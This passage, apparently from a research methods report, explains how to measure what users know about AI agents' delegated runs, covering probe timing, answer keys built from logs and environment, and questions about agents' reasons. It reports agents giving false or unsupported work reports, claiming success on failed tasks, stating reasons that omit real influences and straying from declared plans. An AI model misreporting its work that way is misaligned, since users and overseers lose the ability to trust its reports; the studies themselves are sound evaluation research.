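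Unlike users of a radar screen, users of an agent can type the probe into the chat and copy the reply. The response time would then mostly measure how fast the agent answers, and the reply might be wrong. The researcher can disable the chat during a question, or allow it and log which windows the user opens. The researcher can also use the logs to check whether users read through the trace before they accept the ready prompt. Miles and colleagues discarded answers that took longer than 40 seconds as outliers, but that limit would be too short for users who have to search a trace of several hundred steps. It would be better to allow, say, three minutes and count anything longer as a failure to find the answer.

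### Replaying a recorded run on a shortened clock

A recording of an agent's run can be frozen as completely as a flight simulator. The researcher records the trace, what the user would have seen, and the state of the files and websites at each point. Participants in the laboratory watch the recording through the interface under test as if the agent were working live. Because everyone sees the same run, differences in their scores cannot come from some runs being easier than others.

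A four-hour run has to fit into a session of perhaps 40 minutes. It is better to shorten the user's absences than to play everything at six times normal speed, which would make messages scroll past faster than anyone could read them and cut a five-minute check-in to 50 seconds. If the user would have checked in twice for five minutes, the recording can play those ten minutes at normal speed and compress the other 230 into 30, during which participants do unrelated work. Because each absence lasts only about an eighth as long as it would in a real run, participants will forget less, so their scores on each return will probably be too high.

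The method works worst when participants want to intervene. A recorded agent cannot respond to a correction, so after the point where a participant would have changed its course, the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Researchers can give participants a button marked "I would step in here", ask what they would do, and treat their later answers with caution. Participants also have no stake in somebody else's payment code. They may read more dutifully than a real user would, or care less, and a single laboratory session is unlikely to reveal which.

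### Sending probes through the working day

Psychologists study daily life with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at various moments to report what they are doing or feeling. A researcher could send agent users one or two probes at a time in the same way, while their agents work on the users' own tasks. Of the five substitutes, only this one measures awareness under ordinary conditions, including when the user is in a meeting and has half forgotten the agent.

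If prompts arrive only while an agent is running, users will learn from each prompt that the agent has not finished. The researcher therefore has to send some prompts when nothing is running and include "no run in progress" among the possible answers, which leaves fewer prompts during runs. For example, if six prompts are spread at random over a nine-hour working day in which the agent runs for four hours, an average of 6 × 4/9 = 2.7 prompts will fall during the run. If users respond to 70% of those, the researcher gets 1.9 answered prompts per user per day, or about 190 from twenty users over five days.

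People probably ignore more prompts when they are busy, which may also be when they know least about their agents, so the average score would be too high. Late answers can also inflate scores, because a user who replies after 20 minutes may have looked at the run in between. The software can close each question after two minutes and ask whether the user checked anything before replying. The prompts will also remind people that they have an agent running, and some will check on it more often as a result. Establishing the correct answers is harder too, since the runs involve private code and accounts that the researcher does not control.

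### Random, scheduled and event-triggered timing

A researcher who wants to know how aware users are on average should ask at random moments, so that every minute of the run is equally likely to be sampled. Random probes often miss brief events. If the agent spends ten minutes of a four-hour run sending test refunds to real customers, the chance that at least one of four random probes falls within those ten minutes is 1 − (230/240)⁴, or about 16%.

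Asking at fixed times is simple and gives everyone the same number of chances to answer, but users can learn the timing and check on the agent just before a question is due. A good compromise is to divide the run into half-hour blocks and ask at a random minute within each.

With event-triggered timing, software watches the run and asks a question after something important happens. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* gives two examples of consequential decisions in data analysis. An agent may change the criterion for judging a result, or it may drop incomplete records and so change which population the data represent. Software can detect a deleted file or a submitted form fairly reliably. Assumptions are harder to detect because they may leave no distinct mark in the trace. The probe should also come after a delay, so that the user has time to notice the event.

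Researchers need to correct event-triggered scores before using them to describe the whole run. Suppose that 5% of the run comes soon after important events, and that users answer 40% of questions correctly at those times and 80% correctly the rest of the time. Their true average is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 80 = 78%. If half of the probes follow events, the raw average will be 60%. The researcher can weight the two groups of scores by the share of the run each represents, or report them separately.

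Researchers who stage the events can choose in advance when to ask questions. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, did this with 30 people and a robot dog in a cluttered room. The robot went ahead to find tables where there was work to do, and the participants followed and solved a word puzzle at each. Half saw the robot's position and route through augmented reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the real world. The other half used a map on a phone. Five of the ten tables were decoys, so that participants could not guess where they would go next.

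Each of the three SAGAT probes came at a fixed point tied to a staged event: a remote-controlled car crossing the participant's path, an obstacle at head height, or a person walking past while looking at a phone. At each probe, the headset display turned white, the participant stood still, and the robot stopped. Participants answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, and each set had one question per level of situation awareness. A researcher steered the robot by hand along a set route, and the team adjusted the length of the puzzles so that the robot was in the right place for each probe. Participants who used a phone wore the same headset, so everyone received the questions the same way.

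At the first probe, 13 of the 15 people with the glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone. There was no reliable difference on the basic robot questions at the other two probes, or on any question about the surroundings. Qu and colleagues say that the second probe's robot question was relatively easy, and that by the third the robot was close enough for participants to hear it. A poorly chosen moment affects every participant when the timing is fixed, whereas a few such moments would matter little if the timing were random. Each question also got only 15 answers per interface, half the minimum that Endsley found adequate. The first probe's result (p = 0.02) would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for three questions.

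Asking at fixed points still suits a comparison of agent displays, provided the researcher pilots the points first and uses more of them. For the payment code, the researcher could ask when the agent removes partial refunds, when it first uses the live account, and during a stretch when nothing notable happens.

### Probes that alert the user

A parent who reads "Has the agent paid for anything?" will probably check as soon as the display returns. The probe may measure the parent's awareness correctly and still affect the rest of the session. The timing can also be a cue, because a user who notices that questions tend to follow problems will start looking for problems whenever a question arrives.

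Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, used this effect on purpose to keep people engaged in case automation failed. Eight people monitored a simplified, fully automated air traffic control system. At regular intervals, a window beside the radar showed them a timed yes-or-no question and kept count of their right and wrong answers. When the automation failed, peaks in workload were significantly smaller after participants had seen questions about the higher levels of situation awareness, although safety and the efficiency of manual control did not necessarily improve.

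However, Bacon and Strybel (2012) found no sign that questioning student controllers while they managed traffic changed the students' awareness or their detection of unusual events, according to *Online Tools of Situation Awarenness*, a page from California State University, Long Beach. These students had to watch the radar anyway to direct the aircraft, so there was little inattention for a question to correct. Kim and colleagues' participants only had to monitor, which is closer to the position of someone who has delegated a run. Eight participants is a very small sample, but researchers who study agents should assume, until they have checked, that probes alert users.

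Researchers can check whether probes change how people supervise by leaving some users without them. If 12 of 20 users with probes stop the agent before it deletes the old refund code, and only 5 of 20 without probes do, the probes have probably had an effect. Other precautions take less work. Researchers can ask the same questions at ordinary moments as well as after events, put general questions before specific ones, and ignore a user's later answers about anything an earlier probe gave away.

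Planting errors avoids the problem of when to ask, because it involves no questions. In two of Durso and colleagues' scenarios, people playing pilots made mistakes, such as repeating an instruction wrongly, at times set by cue sheets. Observers timed how long each controller took to correct the mistake. No error came in the first or last two minutes of a scenario, or within a minute of another error. A researcher could plant a faulty step in an agent's run and time how long the user takes to intervene. But a user who notices the fault and decides to leave it until later would look the same as one who never saw it.

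If a researcher discovers during a live run that the agent is about to do real damage, they have to tell the user and should leave that user's later answers out of the analysis.

### Matching the substitute to the research question

| Research question | Substitute | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a user at the screen know about the run without looking? | Hide the display while the agent works | Random within blocks | The user may see the work elsewhere and cannot supervise during the questions |
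| What does a user know at a critical moment, such as just before an approval? | Pause the agent between steps | Event-triggered, with ordinary moments for comparison | Websites, people and background jobs carry on, and sessions may expire |
| How quickly does a display let users find what they need? | Ask in real time with displays open | Random within blocks, with a ready prompt | The user can ask the agent, and the questions interrupt other work |
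| Which of two displays gives users a better understanding of the same run? | Replay a recorded run | Fixed points, piloted first | Participants cannot steer the agent and have no stake in the task |
| How much do people know about their own agents on an ordinary day? | Send probes through the working day | Random, including times when no agent is running | Busy users may not answer, and prompts may lead people to check more often |

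## Building the answer key from agent logs and the environment

Every probe needs an answer that was correct at the moment the user saw the question. For a delegated run, the researcher has to build the answer key from the trace and from the files and accounts the agent worked on. The trace contains both the agent's actions and its claims about them, and neither is proof of what happened.

### Three records of one run

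A good trace shows when each message and tool call happened. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) specifies a session log in which every event has an identifier, a kind and a time. A finished tool call is a separate event with the same identifier as the call that started it, so a researcher can tell when a command began and ended. But a trace lacks anything the tools don't record. If the agent runs a script that emails forty customers, the trace may contain only the command and the word "done". It also lacks later changes, such as a colleague undoing the agent's edit.

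A researcher needs to keep separate records of what the agent said, which tool calls it made and what they returned, and what changed in the environment.

The study of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues includes a case in which the agent's log did not match the browser. The task was to add a Hawaiian pizza from the restaurant TangleTown to the shopping cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. This was the only wrong result in nine completed attempts at the easiest of the three tasks.

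If a researcher had asked this participant how many items were in the cart, "three" would have counted as correct under a key taken from the log, even though it was wrong.

When the same researchers later wrote summaries of finished runs by hand, they deliberately followed the trace, marking a requirement as complete if the trace listed it as complete, even when it was not. That is reasonable for a prototype display, because a real one might have only the trace to work from. But an answer key built the same way would measure whether users believed the agent rather than whether they knew what it had actually done.

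*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 coding agents' reports from real sessions with the preceding conversation and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, so 37% is not the share of reports that misled someone.

Agents' claims of success need the most checking. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

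The agent's own account is still worth keeping because it helps explain wrong answers. Suppose the cart holds two items but the agent's log lists three. Of 40 users asked about the cart, 14 say two items, 20 say three, and six say something else. The 20 probably trusted the log, while the six seem not to know what it contained. A clearer log would help the six at most, and it might lead them to the wrong answer. To help the 20, the interface would have to check the cart directly.

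### From logs to an answer key

The procedure has five steps: timestamp the events, rebuild the state at each probe, write the questions from templates, drop questions whose answers were changing, and have two people check a sample.

Most traces include timestamps, but the clocks on the agent's computer and the outside services may differ. If the payment company's clock runs 40 seconds ahead, a refund it recorded at 14:00:20 happened at 13:59:40, before a 14:00 probe rather than after it. The researcher can measure the difference by starting each run with a harmless action that both systems record.

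A trace of several hundred steps is hard to search, but several tools from 2026 can help. *LEDGER* (2026) sorts a transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other record types, with links back to the original. It also separates what the software captured from what it inferred later, which would be a good rule for an answer key too. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns the log of one coding agent into a timeline of searching, reading, writing and running commands. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows a run as an activity feed, a timeline and a console, and can save copies of the agent's workspace.

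The answer key sometimes needs to show which steps depend on which, as well as their order. For example, if the agent edits the refund module after its last test run, the test result no longer applies to the current code. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, explains that logs give the order of steps but that researchers need a graph to see the dependencies. *AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds such graphs from ordinary logs, but it reports that no benchmark exists for judging their quality, and it does not assess the method on very long traces. For now, researchers should use these graphs to find places to check and take the answers from other sources.

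For each probe, the researcher needs a copy of the project files, the latest test results, records from any accounts involved, and screenshots of websites that nobody in the study controls. It is safest to save these automatically when the question appears. The copies should be stored where the agent cannot read them, or it may find and use them.

Different probes depend on different records. The environment settles questions about progress and about which files the agent has changed. Tool calls settle what the agent did when a login failed, and usually whether it is waiting for the user. (The agent's stated reasons raise separate problems.)

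Evidence also has to concern the right thing. Yang and colleagues required it to match the claim's object, conditions and state, and their cases show how each can go wrong:

- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had pushed to a different repository from the one the developer's pull request used, so the request had not changed.
- A rebuilt plugin passed a test with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally. It hung as soon as the user tried it with the real services.
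- An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described an older version of the code.

Sometimes the records don't show which answer is correct. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims (14%) unresolved for this reason. Users had already challenged all 395 claims, so the records may settle a larger share of ordinary probes, but a researcher should write some spare questions.

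A question template such as "Which of these folders has the agent changed: [folders]?" keeps the wording the same across runs. The researcher fills the gaps from the rebuilt state and adds wrong options, which need as much checking as the right one. If the agent changed a folder and then restored it, that folder is a poor wrong option, because a user who remembers the change could reasonably choose it.

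Researchers should drop a question if its answer changed shortly before it appeared or while the user was responding. Suppose they check from 30 seconds before the question appears until the user responds 12 seconds after it, a window of 0.7 minutes. If the agent switches status once every ten minutes on average, as in the earlier example, there is a 7% chance of a switch in that window. For a question that users answer sixth, the window also includes the time spent answering the first five, so it grows to 1.7 minutes and the chance of a switch rises to 16%.

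An agent that keeps switching between working and stuck is probably in trouble, and users may be least aware of its state then. Dropping questions from these periods could therefore make users seem more aware than they are. The researcher should report how many questions they dropped for each state, and repeat the analysis with those questions included and either answer counted as correct.

To check the answer key, two people should each answer a sample of its questions from the saved files and records, without seeing the key. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far they agree, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues' two coders averaged 0.757 when they sorted claims into types. Even if the checkers find no errors in 30 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. Questions about side effects are few and important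 enough to check every time.

### Two probes worked through

Here the procedure is applied to the payment code and the aquarium, with invented details. Both probes come at 14:00.

| | Payment code | Aquarium |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these already run on the new library: card, bank transfer, gift card, invoice? | Which of these prices has the agent read on the aquarium's own site: adult day ticket, child day ticket, adult pass, child pass? |
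| What the agent said | 13:52: cards, bank transfers and gift cards are done and all tests pass | 13:55: all prices come from the aquarium's site |
| Tool calls | Edits to three payment files; tests pass at 13:49; another edit to the gift card file at 13:56 | Visits to the day ticket and pass pages; a calculation that sets the child pass at 70% of the adult pass |
| Environment | In a copy saved at 14:00, trial payments by card and bank transfer use the new library and the other two use the old one | Saved copies of the pages show both day tickets and the adult pass, but no child pass |
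| Correct answer | Card, bank transfer | Adult day ticket, child day ticket, adult pass |
| Nearest change | Edit to the invoice file at 14:07 | Visit to a ticket reseller at 14:03 |
| Decision | Keep | Keep |

In the coding example, a settings file still sends gift card payments through the old library, even though the agent edited the gift card file. A researcher who looked only at the tool calls might have counted gift cards as moved. Yang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. An agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 results.

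The web question is about the agent's own actions, so the tool calls provide most of the answer. The saved pages are still needed, because a visit to the pass page doesn't show that the page listed a price for children.

A second checker might object that the child day ticket price applied only to Saturdays, while the family plans to go on weekdays. The checkers could then change the question to "a price for any date". Finding this kind of problem takes much less work before the study than after it.

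### Hard cases

**Web pages that change.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took questions for their second study from an existing benchmark and had to update answers that had changed since its creation. Answers to probe questions can change within hours. If an adult day ticket costs $40 when the agent visits the page and $45 when the user sees the probe, "What does an adult day ticket cost?" has two defensible answers, so the probe should ask "Which adult price is the agent using?" The researcher should save each page as the agent receives it, because a later visit, or a visit from another account, may show a different price.

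When an agent's script sends emails or issues refunds, the tool logs may not record them, so the researcher has to check the mailbox or the payment account. The agent should have its own login to distinguish its actions from those of anyone else who uses the accounts. Researchers can't verify "The agent has done nothing irreversible" because they can't check every system the agent could reach. It is better to ask only about the systems the study recorded, for example whether the agent has sent any emails or issued any refunds.

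Some agents hand parts of the work to sub-agents. Tang and colleagues merged the sub-agents' output into the main agent's turns and shortened long turns, to as little as 500 characters in very long sessions. This was sensible for finding complaints, but an answer key needs each sub-agent's full trace. AgentGUI keeps these traces separate. When three sub-agents work at once, "What is the agent doing?" has three correct answers, and the researcher can accept any of them or ask about one part of the task. The main agent may also repeat a sub-agent's false report, so its summary of the work needs the same checks as its final report.

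Agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% and 47% of failed runs, for example by announcing a refund when the database held no record of one. These false successes made up about 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed runs.

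A language model may be unreliable at judging from the trace whether the work was finished. Advani tested five models with several prompts, scoring each combination by the chance that the model found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no combination scored above 0.65. The models tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

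Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model and a set of checks based on common errors. Their detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. However, they also built their correct answers from the trace. The result suggests that a good model can check a report against a trace, which is useful for drafting a key, but it does not show that the model could discover what the trace left out.

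The researcher should therefore define "finished" before the run, as a check that a program or a person can perform on the environment. The check has to use the final version of the work. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, but it had never run the final version of the file.

**Some questions have no agreed answer.** Users may most want to know whether the agent is on track, but people with the same facts can disagree about that. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants changed their goals after seeing partial results. In their second study, the researchers had planned to treat each response as right or wrong, then realised that "insufficient information" was a valid answer to some questions. The first author decided which ones before the analysis.

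A similar problem arose in the test of AgentGUI, in which eight people answered questions about finished runs. The team wrote 14 or 15 questions for each of four runs, then later dropped one that had no correct answer and accepted a second interpretation of two others. These three were about 5% of the questions, even though the team had plenty of time to study the runs.

A vague question can often be split into questions with definite answers. "Is it on track?" might become "How many of the four payment methods already run on the new library?" and "Has the agent used more than half of its time limit?" If the overall judgement matters, the researcher can ask several experts to judge the saved state separately and keep the question only if nearly all of them agree. Otherwise, the question belongs with the self-ratings.

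### Letting a model write the questions

A researcher can write questions by hand when everyone sees the same four runs, but needs a new set for each person when participants work on their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the questions.

The study recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks, which left 54. The students had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Neither group was told that questions would follow.

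After handing in the website, each student answered up to 12 questions without seeing the code, apart from snippets inside the questions. There were three of each type:

- Select the names that exist in your code from a list. GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong options.
- Pick which of two snippets is yours. GPT-5.2 wrote the other one, which did the same thing in a slightly different way.
- Say what a snippet from your code is for.
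- Say what would happen to the website if the snippet changed in a certain way.

For the last two types, the researchers wrote the templates and the model filled in details from the student's code.

The team reviewed 30 questions from a pilot, and a front-end engineer reviewed the templates. To test whether the wrong options gave themselves away, two students answered 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. They scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wrong options were not obvious, although two people is a small sample. In the main study, 94% to 100% of the recall questions passed the accuracy checks, depending on the question type and the group. All 40 sampled questions about purpose or change had correct answers, though in one the model had picked the wrong function and the question still worked.

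Students who used the agent built better websites, and did so faster, but they understood their code less well.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select names in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick your own snippet | 59% | 96% |
| Purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% |
| Effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

The gap is largest when people pick out their own snippet, where the agent users did little better than guessing. This may partly reflect authorship, since people tend to recognise what they typed and can understand a snippet without remembering its exact form. The gap on questions about purpose is stronger evidence about understanding. There is no gap on questions about changes, perhaps because those questions were too easy or because agent users still understood how the website behaved.

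Some purpose and change questions also depended on general skill. One showed a styling rule and asked how it selects elements on the page, which anyone who knows the language could answer. In both groups, students who scored higher on a quiz before the task did better on the questions. A researcher who uses a model to write probes should therefore give every type of question to people who have not seen the run. Their scores also provide a baseline for any later correction for guessing.

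Agent users still scored lower after the researchers controlled for the initial website's accuracy, so the quality of the websites does not seem to explain the difference between the groups. In a second task, all the students extended their websites with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. The researchers' analysis suggests that the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it.

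### A finished product and a run in progress

These questions cover what the code contains and does, which is close to the first two levels of situation awareness. During a run, a user also needs to know whether the agent is stuck, what it has changed elsewhere, and what it will do next, and the questions leave these out. Even the change questions, which resemble projection, are about a hypothetical edit to the code rather than the agent's next action.

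The students also differed from people who delegate because they stayed at the screen for a task of less than an hour, and agent users wrote about six prompts each. A low score could mean that a student had not read the code, or had read it without understanding it. Someone who comes back after two hours away might score low because they never had a chance to see the code.

The questions about AgentGUI are closer in content, because they covered the agent's activity, how it spent its time, and its errors. Participants took 90 seconds per question with 93% accuracy using AgentGUI, and 145 seconds with 80% accuracy using an existing dashboard. But the runs had ended and the displays stayed open, so these scores measure how well people can look things up in a finished record.

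The main practical obstacle is that a running agent may change status while a model writes questions about it. In the student study, writing the questions took one or two minutes, but the submitted websites stayed the same during that time. In a replayed run, the researcher can prepare and check every question beforehand. In a live run, the software can fill templates from the saved state almost at once, and the model can write wrong options for facts that change more slowly, such as assumptions, while the user is away. The software would then have to check each option again just before showing it, because a wrong option such as "the agent has changed the accounting folder" can become true while the model is writing.

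## Questions about the agent's reasons and next actions

Logs and saved files can establish what an agent did, but not why, because a reason is partly a claim about what the agent would have done if something had been different. They also cannot establish what the agent will do next.

Suppose the agent moving the shop's payment code has not run the refund tests. At 13:20 it tried to log in to the payment company's test server, but the server rejected the login. It then wrote that refund tests were out of scope and moved on to invoices. If a researcher asks why the agent hasn't run the tests, one user might answer that it thought they were out of scope, and another that it couldn't log in. The researcher needs a rule for scoring these answers.

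### Three standards for a reason

**The stated reason** is the reason the agent wrote down, in this example that the tests were out of scope. The researcher can mark a user's answer about it using only the trace.

Researchers can find **the tested reason** by changing something the agent saw and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can replace a tool's output, edit the history, force a different action or swap the model, and then let the agent continue many times. For the refund tests, the researcher would replace the server's refusal with a successful login and ask the agent for its next step ten times, then do the same with the refusal left in. Both versions need repeats because an agent can make different choices from the same history. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. If the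 agent starts the refund tests in nine of ten repeats after a successful login and one of ten after a refusal, the refusal probably affected its choice, whatever reason the agent gave.

A researcher can study one decision without rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution (2026)*, which concerns how agents manage their context, describes holding the history fixed, changing what the model sees at one decision, and comparing only that decision. A full rerun can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the change.

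Reruns can mislead when the agent has several reasons. Suppose the user also asked the agent to finish by three o'clock, and the refund tests take an hour. If either the deadline or the refusal would have been enough to make the agent skip the tests, removing only one changes nothing, so neither looks like a reason. The researcher has to remove both to see an effect. If the agent skips the tests only when both are present, removing either one changes its behaviour, so each looks fully responsible. Shah's software can split the credit in such cases. In an artificial example where a failure needed two steps to go wrong, it gave the steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples with known answers, so its accuracy on real runs is less certain.

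**The constraint** is something in the instruction or the environment that explains the step, in this case the refused login. The researcher checks that the server was refusing logins at 13:20 and that the agent encountered the refusal before it skipped the tests. The second check is needed because a real constraint may not have affected the step. If the agent had skipped the tests at 13:10, for example, the refusal could not have been the reason.

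### How well stated reasons reflect what drives the output

If agents' stated reasons were reliable, researchers could use them as the answer key and skip the reruns. Researchers usually check this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young quotes lower rates from 2025 for two models: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

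These rates depend on the classification method and on which text the researcher examines. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who reads only the agent's messages may get a less complete account than one who also reads its reasoning.

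Models can also fail to mention influences in subtler cases. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two models to judge who was in the wrong in descriptions of ethical disputes. When the prompt suggested that the description's author was in the wrong, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. Only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly mentioned the suggestion. These counts include responses that the suggestion did not change, so they are not comparable with Young's rates.

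Both studies used single questions, and agents may differ because they often have to work something out before acting. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models a file-moving task in which some files were locked. Background events switched locks on or off, and the agent was told which file had changed but had to work out its new state from the history. One model, Qwen3-8B, tried to move or delete locked files in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned first. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a slightly different history, the agent followed the swapped reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history.

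So the reasoning drove the action in this task. This is compatible with the hint studies, because a model can act on what it writes without writing down everything that influenced the action. By contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity (2026)* reports that deleting a sentence of reasoning rarely changed general-purpose models' answers to sentiment and maths questions, though it mattered more for some models trained to reason, such as o4-mini. Many of those questions may have been easy enough to answer without the written steps.

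An agent's older reasoning is a less reliable guide to its actions. In Mouseli and Moayedi's task, an agent noted that a file was unlocked, and in some cases an event then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it still moved the file in 31 of 75 such cases. A researcher who wants the stated reason for a step should therefore take it from the text written just before that step, not from the initial plan or the final summary.

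The agent should also put its decision in a labelled field. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the way software inferred decisions from free text. This method found mismatches in 22% to 26% of cases for two models, compared with 0.7% to 1.8% across three models when the models labelled their decisions.

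However, the decisions often did not follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule that meant it should raise, and then only called, because the hand had "marginal strength". A user who had read the rule and the estimate would have expected a raise. About a third of the model's errors that Wang could interpret were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were on the cautious side, so the agent's caution explains the call better than the rule it stated.

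### Which questions about reasons are fair

A question is fair if its wording tells the user which standard applies. The three standards give different questions about the refund tests:

| Standard | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | What reason did the agent give for not running the refund tests? | It said they were outside the scope of the task |
| Tested reason | If the login had worked, would the agent probably have run the refund tests? | Yes |
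| Constraint | What would have stopped the refund tests from running at 13:20? | The test server refused the login |

A researcher can fairly ask "Why has the agent not run the refund tests?" only if the standards for a correct answer agree. If the agent had written that it was skipping the tests because the login failed, the researcher could ask the question as worded and accept the failed login as the answer.

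The constraint question is probably the most useful, because the user can do something about a constraint such as a refused login. The stated-reason question mostly measures whether the user has read the agent's account. A display that prints the agent's explanations in large type would raise scores on it, even if the explanations were wrong. Researchers can still ask it but should report its scores separately. The tested-reason question is the hardest to prepare, and many users would find it hypothetical, so it makes sense to save it for a few important decisions.

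The question "Which step made the run go wrong?" often has no good answer, although it sounds factual. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix software bugs. They restarted the agent many times from different points in each attempt and measured how often it succeeded. In one attempt, the success rate dropped from 9 of 32 restarts to none of 32 after the sixth step, a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

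In 30 of the 47 attempts, though, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. The researchers also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 responses named the step with the largest drop. That step is hard to locate exactly, so this count may slightly understate the models' accuracy. Even so, a researcher should not treat the cause a model names after reading a trace as the correct answer.

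### Evidence that awareness of the future matters

Questions about the future are harder to score than questions about the present, but some evidence suggests they are worth asking. In the study by Durso and colleagues, twelve air traffic control instructors answered three questions about the present and three about the future in each scenario. An expert counted the control actions that remained when the scenario ended, with fewer remaining actions indicating more efficient control.

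Under SAGAT, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly left fewer actions undone, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly left more undone. The four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future left 24 actions undone on average, compared with 8 for the two who did the opposite. Under SPAM, controllers who answered questions about the future more slowly tended to leave more actions undone, though this relationship was weak. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers attend to the present at the expense of the future.

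Knowledge of the present was also related to performance. Under SPAM, controllers who correctly answered more questions about the present got better ratings from the expert who watched them work. Under SAGAT, such controllers were somewhat better at catching planted errors in another scenario. Some of these relationships may be chance, because the sample is very small for this kind of analysis and the researchers let a variable into their statistical models at a threshold of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05.

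Unlike a controller, an agent's user does not carry out the remaining actions personally. But the user also gains from seeing a problem before it arrives, since it is much better to stop the agent before it switches the live shop to new code than afterwards. It would be sensible to ask about both the present and the future and report the scores separately. If a display can improve knowledge of one while worsening knowledge of the other, an average could hide a real difference between displays.

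### What counts as a correct prediction

An air traffic controller can work out from two aircraft's routes whether they are likely to come too close to each other. An agent's course is less settled because, as Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, it emerges during the run as new results change the plan. Researchers can score a user's prediction against the agent's declared plan, what then happened, or the spread of outcomes when the run is repeated.

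**The declared plan** is easy to use if the agent has written one, but agents often depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry out the task without being forced to follow it. On software bugs, the agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model. On two web benchmarks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena and 28% to 45% on Mind2Web. Agents completed longer plans less often. For one model on WebArena, the rate fell from 66% for the shortest plans to 5% for plans of more than ten steps. The test is strict because a single missed step counts as a failure, and an agent is more likely to take the next step in its plan than to complete the whole plan.

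Agents do not always follow plans given in their instructions either. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight versions of its instructions. The standard version told the agent to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix it and check the fix. Agents using GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test. If answers are scored against the plan, the question should therefore be "What does the plan list next?" This tests whether users know the plan, but those who do may still be wrong about what the agent will do.

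Users care in the end about what happened next, and the trace records it. The researcher has to fix the time window and the categories of action in advance, such as running tests, editing code, reading files or asking the user something. Liu and colleagues used software to sort actions into similar phases, and its labels matched almost perfectly with those of two people who labelled 320 actions by hand.

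The user can also change the outcome. Someone who expects the agent to skip the tests may tell it to run them, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. Researchers can ask what the agent will do if nobody intervenes, but if somebody does, they can't check the answer against that run.

**The spread of repeated runs** can still show it, because the repeats start from a checkpoint and continue without the user. A checkpoint has to restore both the agent's context and its environment. *SPROUT (2026)*, a system for training coding agents, saves all the files on the agent's virtual machine and the matching context after each turn. It forbids background processes, so nothing is still running when it saves. *RippleCP (2026)*, which measures how useful checkpoints are to coding agents, leaves running processes and tool sessions out of its checkpoints. An agent restored from one might find that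 a server it had started is gone, and its next action could be to restart it, which the original agent had no need to do.
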